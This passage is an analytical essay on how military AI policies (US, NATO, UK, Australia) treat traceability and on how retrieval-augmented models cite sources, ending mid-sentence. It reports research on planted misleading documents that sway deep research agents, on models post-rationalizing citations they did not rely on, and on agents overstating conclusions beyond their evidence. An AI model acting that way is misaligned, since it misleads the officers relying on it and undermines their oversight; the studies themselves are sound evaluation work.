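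On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, sent senior leaders a memorandum on AI strategy. The department aims to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth writes that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of "imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute.

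The memorandum mentions neither the 2020 principles nor traceability. It uses "interpretable" only once, in describing a deterrence project that is to create "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This use is unrelated to how an operator interprets a model. Another project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but the memorandum does not require these agents to provide sources or explanations.

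In a speech that month, quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" as "objectively truthful" AI that the department employs securely and within the law. He also declared an end to "equitable AI", which contradicts the second of the five principles. He said nothing comparable about the third, traceability. The strategy orders the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with it and to set benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days.

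The traceable principle seems to survive, but with little protection. The GAO's October 2026 report still describes responsible AI as the way the department carries out its ethical principles, and treats the January strategy as the latest step in a series that began in 2019. In April 2026, the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cited both Hegseth's strategy and the department's older data and AI adoption strategy as its authority, which suggests that the services do not regard the earlier guidance as void. But the principles come from a 2020 Secretary's memorandum, not a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive them for a particular project.

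Parts of the strategy may help traceability in practice. Hegseth orders the services to catalogue their data and to document their systems' interfaces well enough for other firms to connect to them. A retrieval program can only cite a stock record or an imagery report that it can find, and good catalogues make such documents easier to find.

The 30-day target makes models harder to understand because what an officer has learned about a model's behavior, and what testers have measured, may no longer hold after an update. Frequent updates also make process traceability more important, since they make it more likely that two officers get different answers about Site K because the model changed.

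Objectivity is a poor substitute for traceability, because a model with no ideological tuning can still count the press article (R3) as a second source and leave out the imagery (R1). The practical way for an operator to check whether an answer is "objectively truthful" is to look at what it is based on. The strategy also makes usage and mission impact the main basis for future funding. User numbers are easy to collect, but a system that gives confident, wrong answers may attract as many users as one that admits its limits.

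### NATO's principle of explainability and traceability

NATO's members agreed on six principles for AI in 2021. The third, "explainability and traceability", commits them to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through "review methodologies, sources, and procedures". This includes verification, assessment and validation by the alliance or its members.

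The principle does not specify who must be able to understand an application, so one that only its developers could understand would arguably comply. "Sources" could mean the sources of a reviewer's information or the sources of an output, though the first reading is more natural. Despite its title, the principle does not require an explanation of any particular output, or a link from an output to a document.

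The allies "commit to" the principles, which NATO calls a baseline because several members had principles of their own. The commitment is political. The principles do not override national law, and the strategy contains no penalty for a member that ignores them. In 2022 NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board, which it describes as a forum for allies that helps put the principles into practice (NATO, 2022).

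NATO's revised strategy of 2024 covers generative AI, which can produce text and images that are increasingly hard to tell from human work. NATO wants to use it "as soon as possible". The revision restates the six principles by name but adds nothing on what traceability means for a language model. It promises standards, assessment templates, review processes and a network of facilities that can test whether an application meets the principles. Without more exact wording, these facilities would have to decide for themselves what "appropriately understandable" requires.

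A common baseline could matter a good deal at Site K, because the decisive report, R2, comes from a partner service. If a language model at that service wrote R2 as a summary of several intercepts, the watch officer would want to know, because the model might have turned "part of the unit" into "the unit". NATO's principle gives the officer's headquarters grounds to ask the partner how it produced the report, but does not oblige the partner to answer.

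### The British principle of understanding

The third British principle, set out in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), is "understanding". "Relevant individuals" must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs", and designers must build in the means for them to do so. The reference to outputs fills the gap in the American text. An officer who understands the chatbot well but misreads its Site K answer does not meet the British principle.

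The ministry expects people in different roles to need different levels of understanding. One person may need only a general idea of what AI can and cannot do, another may need to know when not to use a system, and a third may need to know how it can fail. The ministry concedes that some machine learning systems are "black boxes" and hard to explain fully. For those, it requires that auditors can check the system or its answers thoroughly enough to satisfy whoever is formally accountable.

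The UK Ministry of Defence published a more detailed policy in November 2024, Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The ministry calls it the principal policy framework for safe and responsible AI in defence. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice. Several of its paragraphs apply directly to decision support.

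JSP 936 identifies the main danger as "credibly incorrect outputs" from generative AI, including large language models, which may mislead operators into poor decisions. It requires staff to identify digital systems within the policy's scope that contain AI, and it requires documents and images to state clearly that AI was used in producing them. The labelling requirement is broader than the notice requirement in ICD 505, which applies only where the AI's influence is substantial. On a literal reading, a memo that an officer wrote and a chatbot shortened needs a label under JSP 936.

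The policy itself has such a label, in a note under its foreword. According to the note, "an AI/Human partnership" supported the production of the cover page and foreword, and people alone wrote the rest. Readers can therefore tell which pages to read with more care, but the note does not identify the model or show which sentences the model drafted and which an official wrote.

For high-risk products, whoever is responsible for the risk of a decision should also be able to get information on how people developed, used and assured the AI. At Site K, this would be the commander who decides on a flight path.

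The British paragraph that would help the watch officer most concerns AI that gives "advice" to an operator. Under it, staff should identify alternative sources of information and their provenance. For the Site K answer, the alternative source is R1, and a provenance check would have a fair chance of showing that R3 repeats R2. No mandatory clause in ICD 206 requires this. But the British clause uses "should", so it is a recommendation, and its purpose is narrow: to gauge how much the AI influences the operator's decisions. That influence is large if the operator has no other information. A project team could make this assessment once, during design, and the officer on duty would never see it.

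JSP 936 also requires project teams to identify every group that interacts with the AI or its development, analyse what each group does with it, and determine what understanding each needs to act responsibly. Explanations should then fit each group. Where security or a supplier's intellectual property prevents full visibility, the team should find another way to give sufficient understanding.

The ministry accepts that it may be difficult or impossible to explain in human terms how a system reached an individual decision. "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems," it writes, so they have to be judged mainly by testing. This is reasonable for deciding whether to buy a system, but it helps the user less. If tests show that a chatbot answers 95 out of 100 questions about unit locations correctly, the watch officer still cannot tell whether its answer about Site K is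 wrong without seeing the reports behind it.

The compulsory parts of JSP 936 are not yet fully applied in practice. The cover note calls the document an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many supporting tools were still in development. Organisations that cannot comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. In 2026, Cockburn and Farrow's *AI Assurance in UK Defence* still examined practical challenges in implementing it.

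### Australia and the multilateral declarations

Australian defence scientists published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021 as advice, not government policy. It also has a heading for traceability, which covers how the actions of AI are recorded and so again concerns process traceability.

Two international declarations address the operator's situation more directly. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, launched by the United States in 2023, calls on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make judgments that fit the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The Blueprint for Action from the 2024 Seoul summit goes further, calling for personnel who can adequately understand, explain, trace and trust the outputs of military AI. This is probably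 the most complete statement of the aim in any of these texts, since it covers outputs, tracing and the people who use them. It is also among the weakest in force, because neither declaration is legally binding and China did not endorse the Seoul text.

### Human-machine teaming and trust

Several of these texts describe operators and AI as a team. The UK Ministry of Defence makes human-machine teaming its default approach to AI, arguing that the combination gives better results than either greater autonomy or people alone, and makes problems easier to deal with. Teaming with a chatbot works only if the person contributes something the software does not, which is hard for an officer who sees only the Site K answer.

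The US National Security Commission on AI, a temporary body that advised Congress and the president until 2021, put more emphasis on design. Its non-binding key considerations for responsible AI recommend that agencies define the tasks of the human and the machine early, design the interaction between them deliberately, and document data, models and operation so that others can trace what happened.

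The texts use "trust" in two senses that can conflict. One is close to appropriate reliance, in which operators accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The Defense Innovation Board took this view when it tied trust to training and to knowledge of how a system ought to perform. The UK ministry similarly writes in JSP 936 that trust does not mean handing over all control to AI. The Software Engineering Institute writes "Transparency ≠ trust" in its slides and sets the aim of conveying appropriate confidence.

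In the other sense, trust is a remedy for reluctance to use AI. According to the GAO, the 2022 Pathway presents responsible AI as a way to overcome "uncertainty and hesitancy" and so speed up adoption. This does no harm if the hesitation is unfounded. But an officer is right to hesitate over the Site K answer, and a programme that measured its success by the growth of trust would treat that hesitation as a problem to fix. Experiments can test how citations and explanations affect operators' trust.

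### The texts compared

| Text | Who must understand | What | When | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Board draft, 2019 | Technical experts | Technology, development, operation, data sources | Development and deployment | Advice |
| Department of Defense principle, 2020 | "Relevant personnel" | The same | Development and deployment | Department policy, without the force of statute |
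| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Trained operators | The interface and the system's status | During use | Binding on the department, for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
| Department of War strategy, 2026 | Nobody named | Not specified | Not specified | Binding orders, none on traceability |
| NATO principle, 2021 | Nobody named | AI applications | At the various stages of the lifecycle | Political commitment |
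| UK Ministry of Defence principle, 2022 | "Relevant individuals" | Systems and their outputs | From design onwards | Ministry policy |
| JSP 936, UK Ministry of Defence, 2024 | Each group that interacts with the AI | What that group needs to act responsibly | Development and use | Binding where it uses "must" |
| Australian method, 2021 | Nobody named | A record of the AI's actions | Development and use | Advice |
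| Political Declaration, 2023 | People who use military AI or approve its use | Capabilities and limits | In training, before use | Not legally binding |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | Personnel | Outputs | During use | Not legally binding |

### Whether anyone can test "appropriate"

The American, NATO and British principles all qualify their central requirement with "appropriate" or "appropriately". An obvious objection is that no system can fail such a test. If an officer misunderstands an answer and a strike goes wrong, the department can reply that the officer's understanding was appropriate to the role, and a critic can point to no stated level that the officer failed to meet. Even before anything has gone wrong, two inspectors could examine the Site K answer, with its two real citations and its missing imagery, and reach opposite verdicts without either misreading the principle.

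At international talks on autonomous weapons in 2016, American diplomats defended the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" against critics. In a statement that the Defense Innovation Board quotes at length, they said they had chosen "appropriate" because there is no "one-size-fits-all" standard. They said the right level depends on what the weapon does, how the operator interacts with it, how close civilians are, how quickly conditions may change, and what the mission is. They added that a fixed rule could not account for future technology. The Board applied the same reasoning to explanations. It thought that little or no assurance may be necessary where no life, well-being or property is at risk, and that a higher level should apply where lives are at stake.

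The diplomats were right that the level should vary. Nobody needs a chain of evidence for the adjectives in an award citation, and staff required to provide one would learn to ignore rules. But their argument does not justify leaving the level unstated. Somebody could use the factors they listed to set the level for a given task and write it down in advance.

The analysis of user groups in JSP 936 offers a way to do this. A headquarters could require that an officer who has read an answer about enemy air defences be able to state the number of independent sources, the date of the last direct observation and any doubt about a source. Testers could show real officers invented files and count how many can state these details. The Site K answer would fail on all three points. For award citations, the headquarters could require only that someone check the name and the dates.

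Setting a required level of understanding is harder for a general chatbot than for the systems the diplomats had in mind. A weapon has a known function, so its designers can set the level once. People use GenAI.mil for both award citations and operational questions, sometimes in the same window, so the level has to be set for each use rather than for the tool. Even that is not quite enough, because the use of an answer can change. The watch officer may ask about Site K only to fill in a background slide, for which a loose answer would do, but a planner may use that slide the next day to route an aircraft.

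## How a model produces an answer with citations

ICD 206, JSP 936 and the other texts describe what an operator should be able to find out about an answer, but leave engineers to work out how. Most tools that link statements to documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). With RAG, several of the errors that matter at Site K can arise before the model starts writing.

### From documents to ranked passages

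Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a RAG system for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and command posts in reconnaissance photographs. The system runs without an internet connection, and the paper gives its settings, so a reader can follow a passage through every step.

The software first splits each manual into passages, called chunks, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text and an operator can check a paragraph faster than a manual of several hundred pages. The Brazilian chunks are 1,024 tokens long. Each shares 128 tokens with its neighbour, so a sentence at the boundary appears whole in at least one of them. The software stores the document's title, the page number and a unique identifier with each chunk. These details later become the citation, so the model does not have to produce a title or page number from memory.

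An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the text is about (1,024 numbers in the Brazilian system). Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When an operator asks a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector q, and the software compares q with each chunk's vector d by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two:

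cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose that vectors had only three numbers, for place, movement and equipment (the numbers in real vectors have no such labels). The watch officer's question of whether the battalion is still at Site K becomes (2, 2, 1). The partner report that it has left (R2) becomes (3, 4, 0), and the imagery report of launchers at the site (R1) becomes (3, 0, 4). The cosine similarity to the question is 14 / (3 × 5) = 0.93 for R2 and 10 / (3 × 5) = 0.67 for R1. The press article that repeats R2 (R3) scores about the same as R2. If the software passes on only the two highest-scoring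 passages, the model receives R2 and R3 but not the imagery report. Cosine similarity measures how closely the subject matter matches, not whether a report is true, recent or first-hand.

Many systems add a keyword search to the embedding search, which helps with equipment designations and report numbers that an embedding model may confuse with similar ones. A common way to merge the two ranked lists is to give each chunk 1/(60 + rank) points for its place in each list and add the points.

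The Brazilian system uses a re-ranker instead. The embedding model processes the question and each chunk separately, so it can miss fine distinctions, such as whether a unit has left or is preparing to leave. A re-ranker processes the two together. This is more precise but too slow for a whole collection, so the software applies it only to the 20 best chunks from the vector search. It discards those that score below 0.1 and keeps at most five.

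Finally, the software assembles a prompt from instructions, the remaining passages, the earlier conversation and the question. The Brazilian system also inserts up to 15 rules that it compiles from users' complaints. In one test, a reviewer asked for numbered lists, and later answers used them. A complaint about too many caveats would presumably change later answers in the same way.

The model writes the answer with markers for the passages, and the software can replace each marker with a title and page from its stored details. This makes it hard for the model to cite a document that does not exist. The passage may still not support the statement, because the model decides where to put the marker.

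### Three ways to attach a citation

In the process above, the model cites sources as it writes. A system can instead use a second program to look for supporting sources after the model has finished, or limit the answer to quoted passages.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared the first two methods on a benchmark called ALCE. The models it tested are long obsolete, but the comparison still shows how the methods differ. On one set of factual questions, ChatGPT received five Wikipedia passages and cited them as it wrote, and the cited passages fully supported 73.6% of its sentences. With the other method, ChatGPT answered from model memory and a program then attached the best-matching passage to each sentence. The answers were almost as correct, but the passages fully supported only 26.7% of the sentences, because many correct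 sentences did not resemble any passage the program could find.

The comparison is a little unfair to the second method, since the model wrote without any documents. A developer could let the model answer from retrieved passages and then use the second program to delete or flag sentences without support. Gao and colleagues tried something similar by generating four answers and keeping the one with the best automatic citation score. In the sample that people also graded, support rose from 75.3% to 83.9% by the automatic measure, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% by human grading. Selecting answers by an automatic score inflates that score, so buyers of such a tool should ask for results scored by a different method.

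A citation that software adds afterwards also leaves open what the model relied on, which is the question of citation faithfulness.

The third method gives up some fluency for control. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) describes a system called CRUCIBLE that extracts self-contained sentences from retrieved documents and assembles its report from them. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied "deep research" systems, in which several language-model agents search the web, take notes and write a long report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, they found mistakes in 3.8% of the extracts from single documents, compared with 70.8% of sampled sentences in summary notes that combined several documents. Giving the report-writing agent the extracts instead of the notes raised the share of supported sentences from 64.5% to 69.7%, a modest gain given the standard error of about four points.

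Quotation has limits too. When Gao and colleagues used the opening sentences of the top-ranked passage as the whole answer, the citation scores were almost perfect, but the answers left out much of what the questions asked for. For the Site K question, the safest format is probably a short quotation from each report with the report's number and date, but this format cannot provide a forecast or a course of action.

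### Citation recall and precision

Citation support means that the cited passage, read by itself, backs up the statement. Gao and colleagues defined two measures of it that most later work has used or adapted.

An answer's citation recall is the average score of its statements. A statement scores 1 if it has at least one citation and its cited passages together entail it, and 0 otherwise.

Citation precision is the average score over all citations. A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the statement on its own and the other citations support the statement without it.

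An invented answer about Site K, with four statements and six citations, shows how the measures work.

| Statement | Cited reports | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner service reported on 5 March that the unit had left | R2 | 1 | R2 |
| Imagery of 3 March showed launchers at the site | R1, R3 | 1 | R1 |
| The partner's report came two days after the imagery | R1, R2 | 1 | R1, R2 |
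| The unit has moved north | R2 | 0 | None |

Three of four statements have support, so recall is 75%. Four of six citations score 1, so precision is 67%. R3 is irrelevant to the second statement because the press article does not mention launchers and R1 is enough without it. For the third statement, neither report gives both dates, but removing either one would leave the statement unsupported, so both citations count. The fourth statement is unsupported because R2 gives no destination.

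The watch officer's original answer does better on this test. Its single statement, that the unit has left, cites R2 and R3, and each report supports it alone, so recall and precision are both 100%, even though the answer presents one source as two and omits the imagery. The duplication does not lower the score because Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant citations, which human writers often use to add credibility. In intelligence work, however, the reader needs to know whether a second source adds any credibility.

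The measures also depend on the judge, which is usually another language model. The judge in ALCE agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments.

### Support across a whole brief

Even if citations support nearly every claim a model makes, many of its briefs can still contain an unsupported one. If the citations support each claim with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all n claims in a brief are supported is pⁿ. For 20 claims at 95% each, this is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so nearly two briefs in three would contain at least one unsupported claim. For 90% of such briefs to have no unsupported claims, the support rate per claim would have to be about 99.5%.

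Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that misreads R2 may get three claims wrong at once, and at the same overall error rate, more of the other briefs would then have no errors. In the extreme case, where either every claim in a brief fails or none does, 95% of briefs would be fully supported. The 36% is therefore an illustration, not a forecast, but in either case a commander reading 20-claim briefs would find an average of one unsupported claim per brief.

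### How current systems score

Most recent tests use deep research systems on the open web. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models using research questions from a set of 130. A program extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. An officer who checks only that the link works and the page is on topic would miss most of these errors.

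More searching made the results worse. The share of GPT-5.4's cited claims that passed fell from 79% with a limit of two tool calls, such as searches, to 17% with a limit of 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%.

These figures may be somewhat too low. The program assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may not have been meant to cover them all, and the judge counts uncertain cases as failures. Other tests give higher numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes results of 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search on DeepResearch Bench, one of the two question sets that Onweller and colleagues used. Hirsch and colleagues took 20 questions from the same benchmark and measured recall of 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% for three open-source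 systems.

This spread comes partly from the models and partly from how the scores are defined. Recall counts a sentence as a failure if it should have a citation and lacks one, whereas a score for citation accuracy ignores that sentence. Judges also differ in strictness. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs its judge to accept a citation as relevant if the passage supports "some key points" of the statement. A vendor's claim of "90% citation accuracy" is hard to interpret without the judge's instructions.

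*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) covers the newest models and examines whether a report's main conclusions are stronger than all its cited documents together warrant, which it calls smoothing. One program collected evidence for each claim, another collected evidence that limits or contradicts it, and a judge scored the claim from 1 to 5. Depending on the question set, 25–27% of claims by GPT-5.6 Sol were materially overstated, compared with 45–54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85–93% for Gemini Deep Research. These rates are approximate because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts that a claim was materially overstated.

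One cause was that the systems rarely opened the pages they cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of them. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% and otherwise worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the full documents and told the models to match the strength of their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either measure alone achieved much less. This is consistent with the finding that more searches lower accuracy, since both results favour reading fewer documents more fully. That approach suits a closed military collection better than the open web.

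### Tests on military and intelligence documents

Few public tests use military or intelligence material. The largest is by Solopova, Havlytskyi and colleagues (2026), in *GeopoliticalQA*. They collected 415 public reports on conflicts, sanctions, cyber threats and similar subjects from think tanks, governments and aid organisations, and tested 15 retrieval systems on 4,980 questions. Every system placed the right document among its top ten results for at least 93% of the questions. Finding the right passage was harder, and the best systems scored about 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher score means the right passages ranked nearer the top. A plain keyword search did as well as the best embedding models, though the researchers had used it to build the benchmark, which gave it an advantage.

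A language model wrote the benchmark's questions from passages in the reports, so they share vocabulary with the answers, and real questions would probably be harder. The benchmark's reference answers give a rough idea of how well a system writes from such material. Gemma, a fairly small open model, wrote them with citations from eight retrieved passages. A GPT-5.4 judge rated 69% of the answers as fully faithful to the passages and 8% as broken. In the main tests, models struggled even when they received the right evidence, especially with inferential and risk-oriented questions, the kinds a planning staff asks most.

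Dantas and colleagues ran a pilot on a ten-question multiple-choice test about electronic targets. Their system scored 8 out of 10 in 7.1 minutes when it returned only the letter of each answer. It took 20.3 minutes when it had to justify its choices. Four human analysts averaged 9.5 in 26.5 minutes. The pilot did not measure whether the system's citations supported its answers, although the system's stated purpose is traceability to doctrine.

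The US Defense Department has a plan for such tests but has published few results. In *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) describe six hazard scenarios, which they developed at the research organisation MITRE for the department's test office. In a fictional intelligence case, they rated only one scenario, poor output that nobody detects, high for both technical risk and mission impact. They recommend measuring whether the system retrieves the right passages, whether the answer stays faithful to them, and whether users notice faults. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* lists an open research question from two Air Force units about how to verify that such a system meets ICD 203, including traceability to sources.

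### Missing reports and lost caveats

A model cannot cite a report that the software did not fetch. In ALCE, the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the answers to one set of questions. Developers can instruct a model to state when the passages are insufficient, as Solopova and colleagues did. That works if the search finds nothing useful, but at Site K the search finds R2 and R3, which answer the question, so nothing prompts the model to report a gap. A second search for evidence that the battalion is still there would be more likely to find R1.

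Splitting documents causes a different failure, because it can separate a statement from a warning about its source. Suppose the first page of R2 contains a warning that the source's reliability is uncertain, and the ninth paragraph reports the departure. The software may retrieve the chunk with the ninth paragraph without the warning. The model then writes "the unit has left", and the cited passage fully supports it. An overlap of 128 tokens does not help if the warning is several pages away.

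Hirsch and colleagues check whether the full document supports each extract, to find extracts that have lost necessary context. This check would catch a quotation that reverses the author's meaning, but probably not the missing warning, because R2 as a whole still reports that the unit has left.

Fixing this would take little work, because the software already stores a title and page number with every chunk. It could store the source descriptor that ICD 206 requires in the same way and print it beside each citation. Caveats that apply to a single sentence are harder to handle, since someone has to recognise them first. For those, the system can supply the neighbouring chunks or the whole report.

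### Two reports from one source

R3 repeats R2, but a RAG system has no direct way to detect this. The Brazilian system removes duplicates by comparing hashes, short codes that software computes from a text. Two texts get the same hash only if they are identical, so a journalist's rewording lets R3 pass the filter. Solopova and colleagues found that about 2.8% of their 55,353 chunks were exact duplicates, but did not test for reports that overlap without being identical.

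Repeated passages can crowd other evidence out of the prompt. In a system that keeps five passages, four rewordings of R2 would leave room for only one other. Repeats also make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose that, before any report arrives, the battalion is as likely to have left as to have stayed, and that a source like the partner's reports a departure four times as often when a unit has left as when it has not. After R2, the odds of a departure are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second, independent report of the same quality would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. If R3 only repeats R2, the probability should stay at 80%.

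Better similarity measures would not show whether reports are independent. R2 and R3 have similar vectors because R3 repeats R2, but reports from two observers who both watched the launchers drive away would have similar vectors too. Telling these cases apart takes information about origins, such as a byline, a quoted official or a note on where a service got its information. A system could record each document's origin where it is known and count origins instead of documents. Where the origin is unknown, the system should state in its answer that the reports may not be independent. ICD 206's preference for original sources helps only if someone notices that R3 derives from R2.

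### False and planted documents

A false document can still be relevant and easy to retrieve. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) measured how easily one such document misleads a deep research system. The researchers generated 5,933 misleading documents that supported false conclusions, with varied styles and signs of authority, and gave them to two open systems running on three models and to Gemini Deep Research. None of the reports endorsed the false conclusion without a misleading document, but an average of 54.7% did when the system was given one.

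The experiment measures what happens once a system has a misleading document, not how often an adversary could get one into the search results. Other models that checked the documents directly consistently identified them as misleading, so the weakness lay in how the systems used evidence during a long task. Checks before and after the research reduced how often the systems were misled but did not eliminate the problem.

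Citation measures do not detect a planted article, because the article fully supports the claim that cites it. According to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark audits the full chain from claim to citation to source passage to the reliability of the source. The reliability of the source matters most to the watch officer. A closed collection is harder for an enemy to contaminate than the web, but it may still contain press articles like R3 and partner reports like R2 whose sources could be lying.

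### Sources the reader may not see

Access rules affect both what the system retrieves and what the reader can open. One design filters the collection by the user's clearance before the search. If the watch officer has no access to imagery, the system answers from R2 and R3 alone. This keeps the imagery secret, but the officer gets a confident answer with no sign that contrary evidence exists. A notice that material has been withheld may also reveal too much, because the existence of imagery over Site K can itself be secret.

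The other design searches everything and hides the restricted sources from the reader. The answer then draws on better evidence, but the officer cannot open the restricted citations, and the wording may reveal protected information. A similar problem arises when an officer with full access forwards an answer to a commander or an ally with less access. An automatic judge with access to the whole collection would still give the answer perfect recall, so support scores should come from tests run through ordinary readers' user accounts.

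Charnetzki and Pomales list leaks of sensitive information as a hazard and access controls as a safeguard against improper use, but they propose no test for answers that become misleading because of those controls. Testers could ask the same questions from accounts with different clearances and have a fully cleared reviewer look for conflicting answers. The agency could then route questions that produce conflicts to an analyst who can see all the reports.

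The Brazilian system stores search results for an hour so that it can reuse them to save time, and clears them when someone changes a manual. A system with several levels of access must also keep one user's stored results from reaching another user with a lower clearance.

### Web grounding on GenAI.mil

The War Department claimed at launch that grounding in Google Search makes GenAI.mil's outputs reliable and dramatically reduces hallucination. This is partly plausible, because a model that receives a current web page does not have to guess a date or a name from memory, and the user gets a link to check. The cached pages that BGR describes may be out of date, but a saved copy would let a reviewer see what the model received.

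The evidence that search dramatically reduces false statements is weak. To test the claim, the same model would have to answer the same questions with and without search, and people would have to count the false statements in each set. The launch announcement contained no such comparison. In ALCE, retrieval barely improved ChatGPT's correctness on one set of questions (from 38.3 to 40.4) and lowered it on another (from 18.6 to 12.0), partly because irrelevant passages distracted the model. Those results come from a 2023 model and measure correct answers rather than invented statements, so they show only that retrieval does not always help.

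In more recent tests of Google's commercial models, Onweller and colleagues found that about 94% of the links worked, but the cited pages supported only 48.5% of claims by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 45.2% of those by Gemini 3 Flash. The government version may behave differently, and neither figure shows how the models would have done without search. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with a general promise of reliable outputs. Grounding probably reduces some fabrications but adds another kind of error, a false statement with a real link beside it.

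Web search also finds only what is on the web. If R1 and R2 are secret, a model answering a question about Site K on the unclassified portal can retrieve only R3. The answer would have a working link to a real press article that supports it, but the officer would not see the imagery or the doubt about the partner's source.

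## Whether the cited source was the one the model used

Citation recall and precision measure whether a passage supports a statement, but not whether the model took the statement from that passage. The model may have produced the statement from memory and then cited a passage that happened to support it, and the officer would see the same text either way.

Suppose an officer asks for the maximum range of the missiles at Site K. The model learned 120 km in training, and the manual in the file gives the same figure. If the model answers 120 km and cites the manual, the answer is correct and the manual supports it. A month later, a new edition of the manual gives 150 km for an improved missile. A model that relied on the manual will now answer 150 km, but one that relied on its training may repeat 120 km and cite the new edition.

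A citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited passage to produce the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, also require the passage to support the statement. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage to cite.

### Tests with planted words

Adding irrelevant text to another document should not change a faithful citation. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Cohere's Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model optimised for RAG. The model answered questions using five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different passage and ran the model again.

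Among answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it came from a random document, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. The paper's abstract describes this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57% of citations, which is too strong. The test shows that the model often cites a passage because a few words match, but not that its original citations were unfaithful.

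The test also lacked a control without planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) added one in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, using a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted four words from the model's answer in a passage it had not cited. The citation moved to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Without the planted words, the rate is zero by design because the prompt is identical to the original.

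The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. The model cited 79–90% of these after planting, but it cited all of them without planting, because the researchers had selected them on that basis. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the rate was 11–20%. The 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such passages may therefore partly reflect citations the model would have made anyway. Their 57% is harder to explain this way. One possible reason for the gap is that Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original one, whereas Command R+ could cite both.

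In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. Khan and Bhuyan think a reader who checked this citation would find the matching words and be reassured, but the summary does not mention the film, so it should not reassure a careful reader. They also concede that they did not check their cases by hand, and that a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite a passage that now contains the words of its answer.

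Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model using reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on one set of questions. This is plausible, since the training did not reward correct citations. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points, but it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

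In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones made the model add or drop the citation. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors, so citing may run partly in parallel with answering. The study tested only one small model on questions about single facts. If larger models work similarly, they could easily cite the press article (R3) instead of the partner report (R2), since both name the battalion and Site K.

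Van Dort and Heuss conclude that nobody can judge faithfulness from inputs and outputs alone. That is true of a single answer, but an outside tester can learn more by changing the documents and running the model again.

### Removing a source

A removal test takes a source out of the prompt and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. The software does not need a new answer. It feeds the old one back to the model and multiplies the probabilities that the model assigns to each token. The effect of R2 is then

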